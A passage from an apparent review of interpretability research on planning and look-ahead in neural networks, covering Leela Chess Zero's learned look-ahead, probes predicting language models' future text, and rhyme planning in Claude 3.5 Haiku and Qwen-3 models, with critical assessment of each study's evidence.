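The follow-up was not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three studies of the network's internals. Du and Chung (2026) ran a different kind of check in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, although Chung had also worked on the study by Bush and colleagues. They gave a group of AI agents the research question and a trained Sokoban network, but no internet access and none of the results. On average, the agents recovered 8.3 of the original study's 11 findings. They did better on the probes than on the interventions, and they missed the bidirectional planning. The agents used language models released in 2026, which could have learned about the 2025 study in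 training. But recall alone is unlikely to explain the result, because another research system using the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings.

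## Chess: look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In chess, unlike Sokoban, a plan has to work against an opponent's replies. Chess programs usually handle this by search, which means working out where many sequences of moves and replies would lead. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess program built around a neural network, and it also uses search. But its network plays well even without search, so researchers have asked whether the network itself has learned to look ahead.

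### The network and the search around it

In normal play, Leela's search builds a tree of possible positions, starting from the one on the board. It follows a path down the tree again and again, and at each position it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the network assigns to the move, Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, and c is a weight. The second term favours moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates Q for every move on the path. When the search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits.

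The part of the network that produces P is the *policy network*. In training, it learns to predict from the position alone how often the search will visit each move. A program that uses a slightly smaller version of this network and no search has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It receives the board directly, unlike the chess language models that Karvonen studied, which had to reconstruct it from a list of moves. Each of the 64 squares is one token, and every square can attend to every other. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed that the network might similarly store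 future moves on the squares where they take place.

### A knight sacrifice

To test whether Leela looks ahead, the researchers needed positions in which looking ahead would help. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the puzzles that Leela's policy network solves but a much smaller network (390,000 parameters) does not. They also required the opponent's best reply to be easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles.

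In one position, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook move should be stored on h4 while the network is still choosing the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made an altered board by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They chose alterations that made Leela reject the winning move but hardly affected the small network, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss the difference. In the example, the altered square was h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and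 measured how much the log odds of the winning move fell:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability.

In the early layers, patching mattered most on the altered square, h6. In the middle layers it mattered most on h4, where the rook will land, and in the late layers on g6, where the knight is about to land. The averages over all puzzles followed the same order. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found that the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

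Patching the square where the second move, the opponent's reply, lands had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation.

### From the third move back to the first

The information on h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues found that attention head 12 in layer 12 seems to carry it. An attention head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, that sets how much information passes from one square to the other. The researchers set to zero only the weight for passing information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 (a drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% to 18%). Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to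 zero had a much smaller effect.

They also found heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves. A "rook head", for example, connects squares that a rook could travel between. By inspection, they identified 22 knight, 27 bishop and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. Such heads could compute what a piece would attack after a future move. To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from passing information out of that move's landing square. They used puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that it had further consequences to compute. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

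Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move will land. It works much like an attention head and gives each square y the score

score(y) = hᵧᵀ M h₁

where hᵧ holds the activations at y, h₁ those at the first move's landing square, and M is a learned matrix. The square with the highest score was the right one in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

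The random network is a weak baseline. In many of these puzzles the third move is probably a check or a capture, and a predictor that knows which squares allow a check or capture could do much better than 15%. Jenner and colleagues did not test such a predictor. The interventions are stronger evidence than the probe because they show that the network uses what it stores on that square.

Jenner and colleagues are careful about what they claim. They studied only one line of play per puzzle and only unusually hard positions, and they do not describe the algorithm the network uses.

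### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. This count includes both players' turns, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe for its landing square did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

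The effect's strength depended heavily on where the moves landed. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player's next move landed on a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weaker when all three moves landed on different squares, and weakest when the player recaptured on the square of the opponent's capture. This order was the same for the third and fifth moves and roughly the same for the seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances, instead of a separate rule for each.

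The head that Jenner and colleagues identified is more specialised than it appears from their averages. Cruz found that it matters most after such sacrifices, especially when they lead to checkmate. Another head in the same layer, head 17, has a similar effect in longer lines that do not end in checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, no single head had a large effect.

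Cruz also looked for the opponent's moves in the network. As in the first study, patching their landing squares had little effect when no other move used the same square, but probes could read the moves with high accuracy. The network therefore holds information about the opponent's replies, although it is unclear how the network uses that information.

### Two lines at once

To test whether the network looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and both moves had predictable continuations. Only about 600 qualified. Patching the landing square of either line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. The effects were small, and the results for each type of puzzle come from only 36 to 111 puzzles.

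This is evidence that the network processes both lines, since information about a later move in B affects how likely B is. But it does not show that the network compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that makes B's first move less likely makes A's more likely. Two separate computations, each raising the score of its own first move, would produce the same result. Consistent with this, Cruz found that head 12 in layer 12 mostly carried information within each line rather than between them.

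### Puzzles solved and then lost

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) found that the network often does not play the winning move even when look-ahead finds it. They used a *logit lens*, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at a given layer. In their version, they switched off the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers and sent the activations through the normal output stage. They called a puzzle *forgotten* if the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

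In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with the queen capturing on f1. The network ends up preferring to retreat the queen to c8:

| Layer | Playing strength (Elo) | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 993 | 66% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,082 | 59% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 1,356 | 88% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 1,670 | 31% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 2,268 | 6% | 37% |

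*Playing strength comes from a tournament between versions of the network that play the top move at each layer.*

The last layers more than double the network's rating, so they greatly improve its play overall, although they make it worse in this position.

Using almost the same filters as the first study, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. For each forgotten puzzle, they checked that the network would find the rest of the winning line after the first move was played. They then repeated all three original analyses.

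The results had the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large influence in the middle and late layers. The log odds of the winning move again fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles when the single attention weight was set to zero. In the example above, the winning move's remaining probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

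These results show that look-ahead is active in forgotten puzzles, but not that it produced the intermediate solution. In the example, capturing on f1 already had a probability of 46% after the network's first layer, probably because early layers favour captures. Captures make up 78% of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles, so some puzzles may count as solved by an intermediate layer only because that layer favours captures.

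Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut the one attention weight, the winning move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. When they also cut the matching weight in a head of the next layer, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control. They consider these figures lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. Look-ahead is therefore necessary for the intermediate solution in a large share of these puzzles, but nobody has shown this for most of them.

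### Why the last layers reject the winning move

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning that the player falls behind in material at some point in the winning line. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. The 87.3% figure is partly a result of the filters, which select for sacrifices among solved puzzles too. In a fairer comparison, using 10,000 puzzles chosen without those filters, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

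Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers have a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they borrowed formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which give a position a score for features such as the safety of each king or the threats each side poses. For each layer they computed

preference = sum over all moves of (probability of the move × change in the score after it)

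Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers put more weight on attacking. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then shifted the activations in layer 13 in the direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, the change raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped far less.

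This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that the change simply uncovers solutions that look-ahead has already found. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. A general push towards aggressive moves would help with both kinds of puzzle, because their solutions are so often aggressive. The change was large, about half the typical length of the activation vector. Sandmann and colleagues have not traced how the network implements the preference, although they found that in most forgotten puzzles the last layer's MLP finally removes the winning move from the top.

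Leela's network probably fails on the forgotten puzzles because safe moves are usually right in the games it learned from, and it also plays them in rare positions where they are wrong. The training goal does not explain the failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move, so the network would have learned to play that move if the positions had come up in training. Given enough time, the full program with its search also finds the winning move.

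### What the follow-ups changed

Jenner and colleagues had shown that look-ahead matters for the output in puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann and colleagues reproduced the mechanism, including in puzzles where the network fails. In these puzzles, other parts of the network can outweigh look-ahead, so finding the mechanism is not enough to predict the move, and a missed winning move does not show that look-ahead is missing.

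The reproduction was not fully independent, because all three studies examined the same trained network and both follow-ups built on code that Jenner and colleagues released. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but they tested for look-ahead in only one.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

The first study used 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original collection, which contains only positions with one clearly winning move. The results therefore don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues make no claim about this and expect simple rules to be enough in many positions.

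The filters also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. The moves usually share a square because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. When Jenner and colleagues separated the two groups, nearly all the effects were much weaker in puzzles where the squares differ. In that group, the single attention weight mattered less than the head's other weights combined. The averages are therefore more representative of sacrifices than of hard positions in general.

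The main effect did not come from the filters, which select puzzles by what the two networks output, not by what happens on future squares. The effect also remained when the follow-up removed the most worrying restriction, that the network has to solve the puzzle.

A subtler problem is that the small network has less than 1/250 of the large one's parameters. A puzzle it fails to solve may require look-ahead, or may only require more detailed patterns than a small network can store. Strong human players recognise many sacrifices at a glance because they have seen similar ones before, and a large network could have learned to do the same.

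### Whether this is search

As in Sokoban, search requires more than look-ahead. The network would also have to generate several lines, judge the positions they lead to, and choose its move by comparing them. Leela's external search does all of this. It uses P to help choose which lines to try, records in Q how good they turned out to be, and picks the move based on visit counts.

There is some evidence that the network carries out parts of this process. Cruz's results suggest that it can process two lines at once. The piece-movement heads may help to judge a line, since they seem to compute what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached. But no experiment has found a value attached to each line or a step that compares the lines.

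The experiments also don't show whether the network considers the opponent's different options. A search has to check the best replies to a move, because a single good defence can refute it. The filters removed most puzzles with more than one plausible reply, so the experiments could hardly have detected such a check even if the network performs one.

The evidence therefore supports look-ahead along one line, and perhaps two in parallel, but not search. Cruz goes further and says that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For the third move alone, the difference may be small, since "a rook on h4 would give checkmate if the pawn were gone" is both a pattern on the present board and a short piece of look-ahead. Stored patterns less easily explain the use of similar mechanisms for later moves, but the effects are also weakest for those moves.

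In Sokoban, researchers made the network follow a different plan by changing the moves stored in its memory, then traced how it builds a route. None of the chess studies has similarly replaced the stored third move with another and checked whether the network changes its first move to prepare for it.

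## Reading a language model's future text from its activations

The evidence for look-ahead in Leela came mainly from interventions, but early claims about look-ahead in language models had weaker support. Researchers trained probes to predict text that a model had not yet written, and some called the result planning.

### Several tokens from one vector

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The activation vector at "in" has to produce "New", and the researchers asked whether it already encodes "York" too.

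Linear probes given only this vector predicted the second token correctly about 25% of the time at layer 14. Another method used GPT-J itself as the decoder. The researchers trained an unrelated prompt to bring out the information in the vector, inserted the vector into the model's run on that prompt, and checked whether the model produced the original continuation. This method predicted the second token correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline based on token-pair frequencies.

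The 48% figure makes the method look better than it is. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. According to the formulas that define the method, the model also received the tokens between that position and the one it had to predict, so it only had to produce "York" after being given "New". The baseline was also weak, because token pairs ignore nearly all of the context, while the vector can carry information from the whole preceding passage (535 tokens on average). A predictor that reads the same passage would be a fairer baseline.

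In ordinary text, information about future tokens fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on three models and found that the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a predictor based only on how common each token is. They used just 1,000 training examples, so better-trained probes might predict further ahead. The distance also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that activations carried information about only the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but about much later tokens in path-finding problems.

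### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, made a much larger claim: that a model plans properties of its entire answer before it writes the first token. They gave prompts to four chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters and to the base models behind them. They saved the activations from the prompt, let the model answer, and trained small nonlinear probes to predict six properties of the answer:

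- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal the model would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

For the chatbots, the predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones. The probes for the other four properties did better than random guessing. They also worked, though less well, on a second dataset for the same task. Within each model family, larger models gave higher scores.

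Dong and colleagues define response planning so that any non-trivial prediction counts as evidence of it. But they did not compare their probes with a predictor that sees only the prompt's text, which may be enough to predict a lot about the response. For example, a hard mathematics problem tends to need more steps, and a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to continue with a duck than a lion.

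The models were much worse than the probes at estimating the length of their own answers. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that models plan more than they can report. A simpler explanation is that the probes had learned from many examples how long the models' answers to different kinds of prompt tend to be, while the models had no such training.

They also probed for two of the properties throughout the answer. Probe accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as the model outlining the answer, then focusing on local writing, then returning to the plan. However, they reused the probes from the earlier experiments, so the fall may only mean that the model stores the same information differently once it is writing.

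### Predictable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a simple example of why such probes are not enough to show planning. Suppose a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After 4, a probe could easily predict that 10 will come three numbers later. But the model doesn't need a plan, because it can add 2 to the latest number each time.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to count down to 0 from a number in the prompt. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the length of the answer with an average error of 5 tokens, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. The prompt contains the starting number, so the probe only has to read it, and the model can write the answer by subtracting 1 until it reaches 0.

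Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. First, the model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. Second, the same representation must shape the words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas". If deleting this representation stopped the model from writing "Austin", the first condition would be met. But the model would probably write "is" even without the representation, so the second condition would not be met.

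The second condition is strict. A model could settle on a multiple-choice answer and then write an explanation that would have been the same for any option. That model would fail the condition, although many people would say it had decided in advance. The first condition is harder to dispute, but Dong and colleagues did not test it. They leave the causal role of these representations to future research.

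### Swapping the end of the prompt

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen tested this condition for the animal stories. They took 1,000 opening sentences from a collection of children's stories and asked models to continue each with a sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept only the stories with the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe's F1 was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer except the first, reproducing the original finding. Scores for the newer Qwen-3 models varied from below 0.5 to nearly 0.6.

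They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first prompt, they replaced the activations at its last token, in every layer, with those from the second prompt. If the information the probe read had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested. In more than 70% of cases, the animal did not change. Some of the switches to the second prompt's animal may have been chance, since a model switching at random to one of the other three animals would pick that one about a third of the time.

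The swap replaced everything the probe could have read at that position, so it is good evidence that this information seldom determines which animal the model names. It does not rule out that the model had already chosen the animal, because the model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt and might have stored or recomputed its choice elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that it had, because the words before the animal rarely narrow down which one it will be. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" would fit many other animals. Hanna and Ameisen did not run the test on the other five properties.

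### Prepared for later, or useful by accident

A model's activations can predict later text even if the model does not plan. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why activations predict later text. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. For example, recognising that a passage is a recipe helps to predict the next word and also many words after it.

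The two can be separated by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, an error at one position adjusts the computation at that position and at all earlier ones, so earlier positions learn to prepare useful information. Wu and colleagues removed this second effect, which they call *myopic* training. If ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, the two methods follow these gradients:

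ordinary: sum of ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ over all i and all j ≥ i

myopic: sum of ∂ℓᵢ / ∂θᵢ over all i

A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but training doesn't optimize them for later predictions. If pre-caching matters, the myopic model should predict worse than an ordinarily trained one.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position n, a small transformer received a random number xₙ and a switch. With the switch off, the correct output was xₙ. With the switch on, it was

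sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of the current number doesn't help with the current output, but computing it immediately saves the model from computing ten sines at once later. The ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering 0 gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of them were never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

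The probe score is also easy to interpret here. A number x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship, so a linear probe that recovers the sine from the activations cannot have computed it from the input.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) was 3.28, and the myopic model's was 3.40. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the benefit of context, (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28), without being trained to prepare for later tokens. For a model of this size, the breadcrumbs explanation accounts for most of the benefit.

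Wu and colleagues continued the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopic version fell further behind as model size increased. All these models had started with ordinary training, so some of the difference may reflect how hard it is for a large model to unlearn what it learned then. But the trend is a reason not to apply the GPT-2 result to much larger models.

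Neither explanation settles whether a model plans. The small transformer computed its sines in advance without choosing any later output. A model can also plan without pre-caching. Hanna and Ameisen report that, in their main experiments, some Qwen-3 models represent "accountant" in time to choose "an" rather than "a". This representation helps predict the very next token, so myopic training would reward it too.

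### What the prompt already gives away

Several studies from 2026 add the comparison that Dong and colleagues left out. For the length of answers to school mathematics problems, Merzouk and colleagues measured these average errors with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Predictor | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Always the median length | 58.7 |
| Length and wording of the prompt | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
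| Variation between repeated answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The last row is roughly the best that any predictor could do from the prompt, because the model's answers to the same question vary in length. The probe closes about half of the gap between the predictor based on the prompt's wording and this limit, (50.5 − 42.3) / (50.5 − 34.8) = 0.52. The wording explains half of the probe's advantage over the median. A predictor that captured more about the problem than word counts do would probably explain more.

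*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used stronger text-only predictors. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each one by whether it brought a change in a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. The text-only predictors used vectors that a separate embedding model computed from the story so far.

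For the next event, the probes did better in all four models. The scores below are average precision, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Label frequencies only | Best text-only predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

*Best of the two main text-only predictors, computed from the reported differences.*

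Text-only predictors achieve 57% to 81% of the probes' improvement over label frequencies. The probes also outperformed label frequencies at predicting events at least four steps ahead, but they did not reliably outperform the text-only predictors beyond the next event. Their clear advantage is therefore limited to that event, which starts only about 340 characters later on average. Comparing the probes with label frequencies alone would have suggested look-ahead over four events.

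Two other papers compared probes with text-only baselines and had different results. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), probes predicted the layout of a picture before a language model drew it, and their R² was on average 0.164 higher than the baseline's across eight models. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes predicted whether a model would decide to intervene, but before the model wrote out its reasoning they were only modestly better than a classifier trained on the prompt's words. Their advantage was large afterward, which suggests that the model makes much of the decision while reasoning.

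*LARFT* (2026) is less careful. It still treats a correlation between activations at the first generated token and the final length of the output as a sign that the model has formed a global strategy.

### Readable, steerable, but not shown to be a plan

A text-only baseline can show that activations contain extra information, but not that the model uses it. So Merzouk and colleagues added their probe's direction to Llama's activations as it wrote. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, the average answer length fell from 227 tokens to 155 or rose to 283. They did not try random directions, so the effect may not be specific to this one. They also avoid the word "plan" because their results do not show that the model uses this information when its activations are unaltered.

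Jung and colleagues did include a random direction. In OLMo, pushing the activations towards events that change relationships raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing away from them lowered it by 24. The random direction could not explain both changes. In Gemma, whose next events were at least as easy to predict from its activations as OLMo's, pushing either way reduced the share and often ruined the text. A direction that predicts the next event well therefore may not control it. The researchers also applied the push at every token of the story, so even the OLMo result does not show that the activations at the end of one event normally determine the next.

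The claim that a model's activations contain information about text it has not yet written has held up, but in a narrower form. For answer length and the next story event, the activations contain information that the tested text-only predictors could not find. Much of the original probe scores could still come from the prompt, and most of Dong and colleagues' six properties have no comparable baseline. The evidence that models use this information is weaker. Steering can change answer length and, in one model, the mix of story events, but replacing the activations that predicted the animal usually left the animal unchanged.

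The broader conclusion that models plan their answers as soon as they have read the prompt no longer has adequate support. Dong and colleagues treated being able to predict later text from a model's activations as evidence of planning, and the one direct test of that interpretation produced evidence against it. Models may still plan some of what they write, but showing this requires changing the supposed plan and checking whether both the later word and the words before it change to match.

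## Rhyme planning in language models

Rhyming verse is well suited to testing for planning because the rhyme word has a known place at the end of the line, but the model can choose the word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They concluded that Haiku often picks a rhyme word at the line break, before it writes the line that ends with it. Since then, several groups have looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results.

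### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected *improvisation*, in which the model writes most of the line first and finds a word that rhymes and makes sense only at the end. But the model could also have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that leads to it.

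"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced the choice of "rabbit" back through the model using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Much of the influence on that choice came from features active at the line break after the first line. The first line's last word, "it", activated features for its sound, which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

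To check this on the model itself, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. They applied this change to one token at a time and measured how likely a different final word became. The change had an effect only at the line break.

The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features at the line break fed into features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote a line that suited "habit" and had no comparison. Haiku therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions in this couplet. The representation of "rabbit" causes the model to write that word later (*forward planning*) and shapes the words that lead up to it (*backward planning*).

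Lindsey and colleagues then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. Other lines were less natural, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

The 70% measures how well Haiku can write towards a word that researchers have placed at the line break, not how often Haiku puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest the transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes.

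### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.) They began with plans that reach only one word ahead. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the following word will be "accountant", but "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 required "an".

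The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen found that its features for "accountant" activated features for outputting "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five in cases the model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The changes hardly affected "a", probably because the model outputs "a" unless something prompts it to do otherwise.

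A model could write "an accountant" without planning if it treats the words as a single stock phrase. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, in which 4 of 5 dogs have left and the model has to continue "Now there". The correct verb is "is" because one dog remains, and "is 1" is not a stock phrase. The smallest models could work out the number but wrote "are 1 dog". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always got the verb right. In a third task, on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the models did worse and had few features for the planned word, so the ability does not extend to every case of grammatical agreement.

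Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average activations near the end of questions whose answer is "heart", subtracted the average for questions whose answer is "eye", and added the difference to the model's activations while it read a new question about eyes. The models then answered "heart" more often, and also used "a" instead of "an" more often.

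Such a change could affect only the article, and the article could then change the answer. Maar and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B with a question about 7 keys, of which 4 were lost. Steering towards the answer 1 instead of 3 made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. However, this was one of the prompts on which steering worked best. Across all such questions, it changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases.

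### Fetching a rhyme near the end of the line

Rhyming requires planning over a longer distance, typically six to eight tokens. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

In the larger models, they found a circuit that works quite differently from the one in Haiku. For the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid":

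1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a planned ending.
2. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse become active.
3. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the "-ayed" sound are active.
4. The sound features become active in the second line too, and they eventually make the model write "laid".

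The features in the second step control when the model rhymes. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon, sometimes several times in a row ("Beneath the gray lay stray"). When they suppressed the features, the same models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

The sound features at the end of the first line are the best candidate for a plan. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and strengthened the sound features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is fairly strong for models that rhyme about 60% of the time at best, and it meets the condition for forward planning.

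Backward planning also requires the second line to lead up to the new rhyme. Changed words alone don't show this, since almost any disturbance would change some of them. Hanna and Ameisen therefore compared two versions of each second line, one written with steering and one without. They removed the last word of each version and had the steered model supply it. If the model had written the steered line to suit the new rhyme, it should produce that rhyme more easily there than in the original line, but it did about equally well in both. When they stopped steering, the model completed the steered lines with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. The steered lines therefore suited the old rhyme about as well as the new one, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models do little backward planning in couplets.

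They found some exceptions over very short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened features of this kind in ordinary prose, the largest model sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word. However, only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

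Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about rhymes with simpler tools. Their project page on Manifund, a site for funding research, explains that they wanted quantitative evidence because Anthropic's came from a single prompt. (This overlooks the 25 poems.) The computing cost only $600 to $800, since their method needs no transcoder. They collected first lines for ten rhymes and computed a steering vector for each of 20 pairs:

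steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old rhyme)

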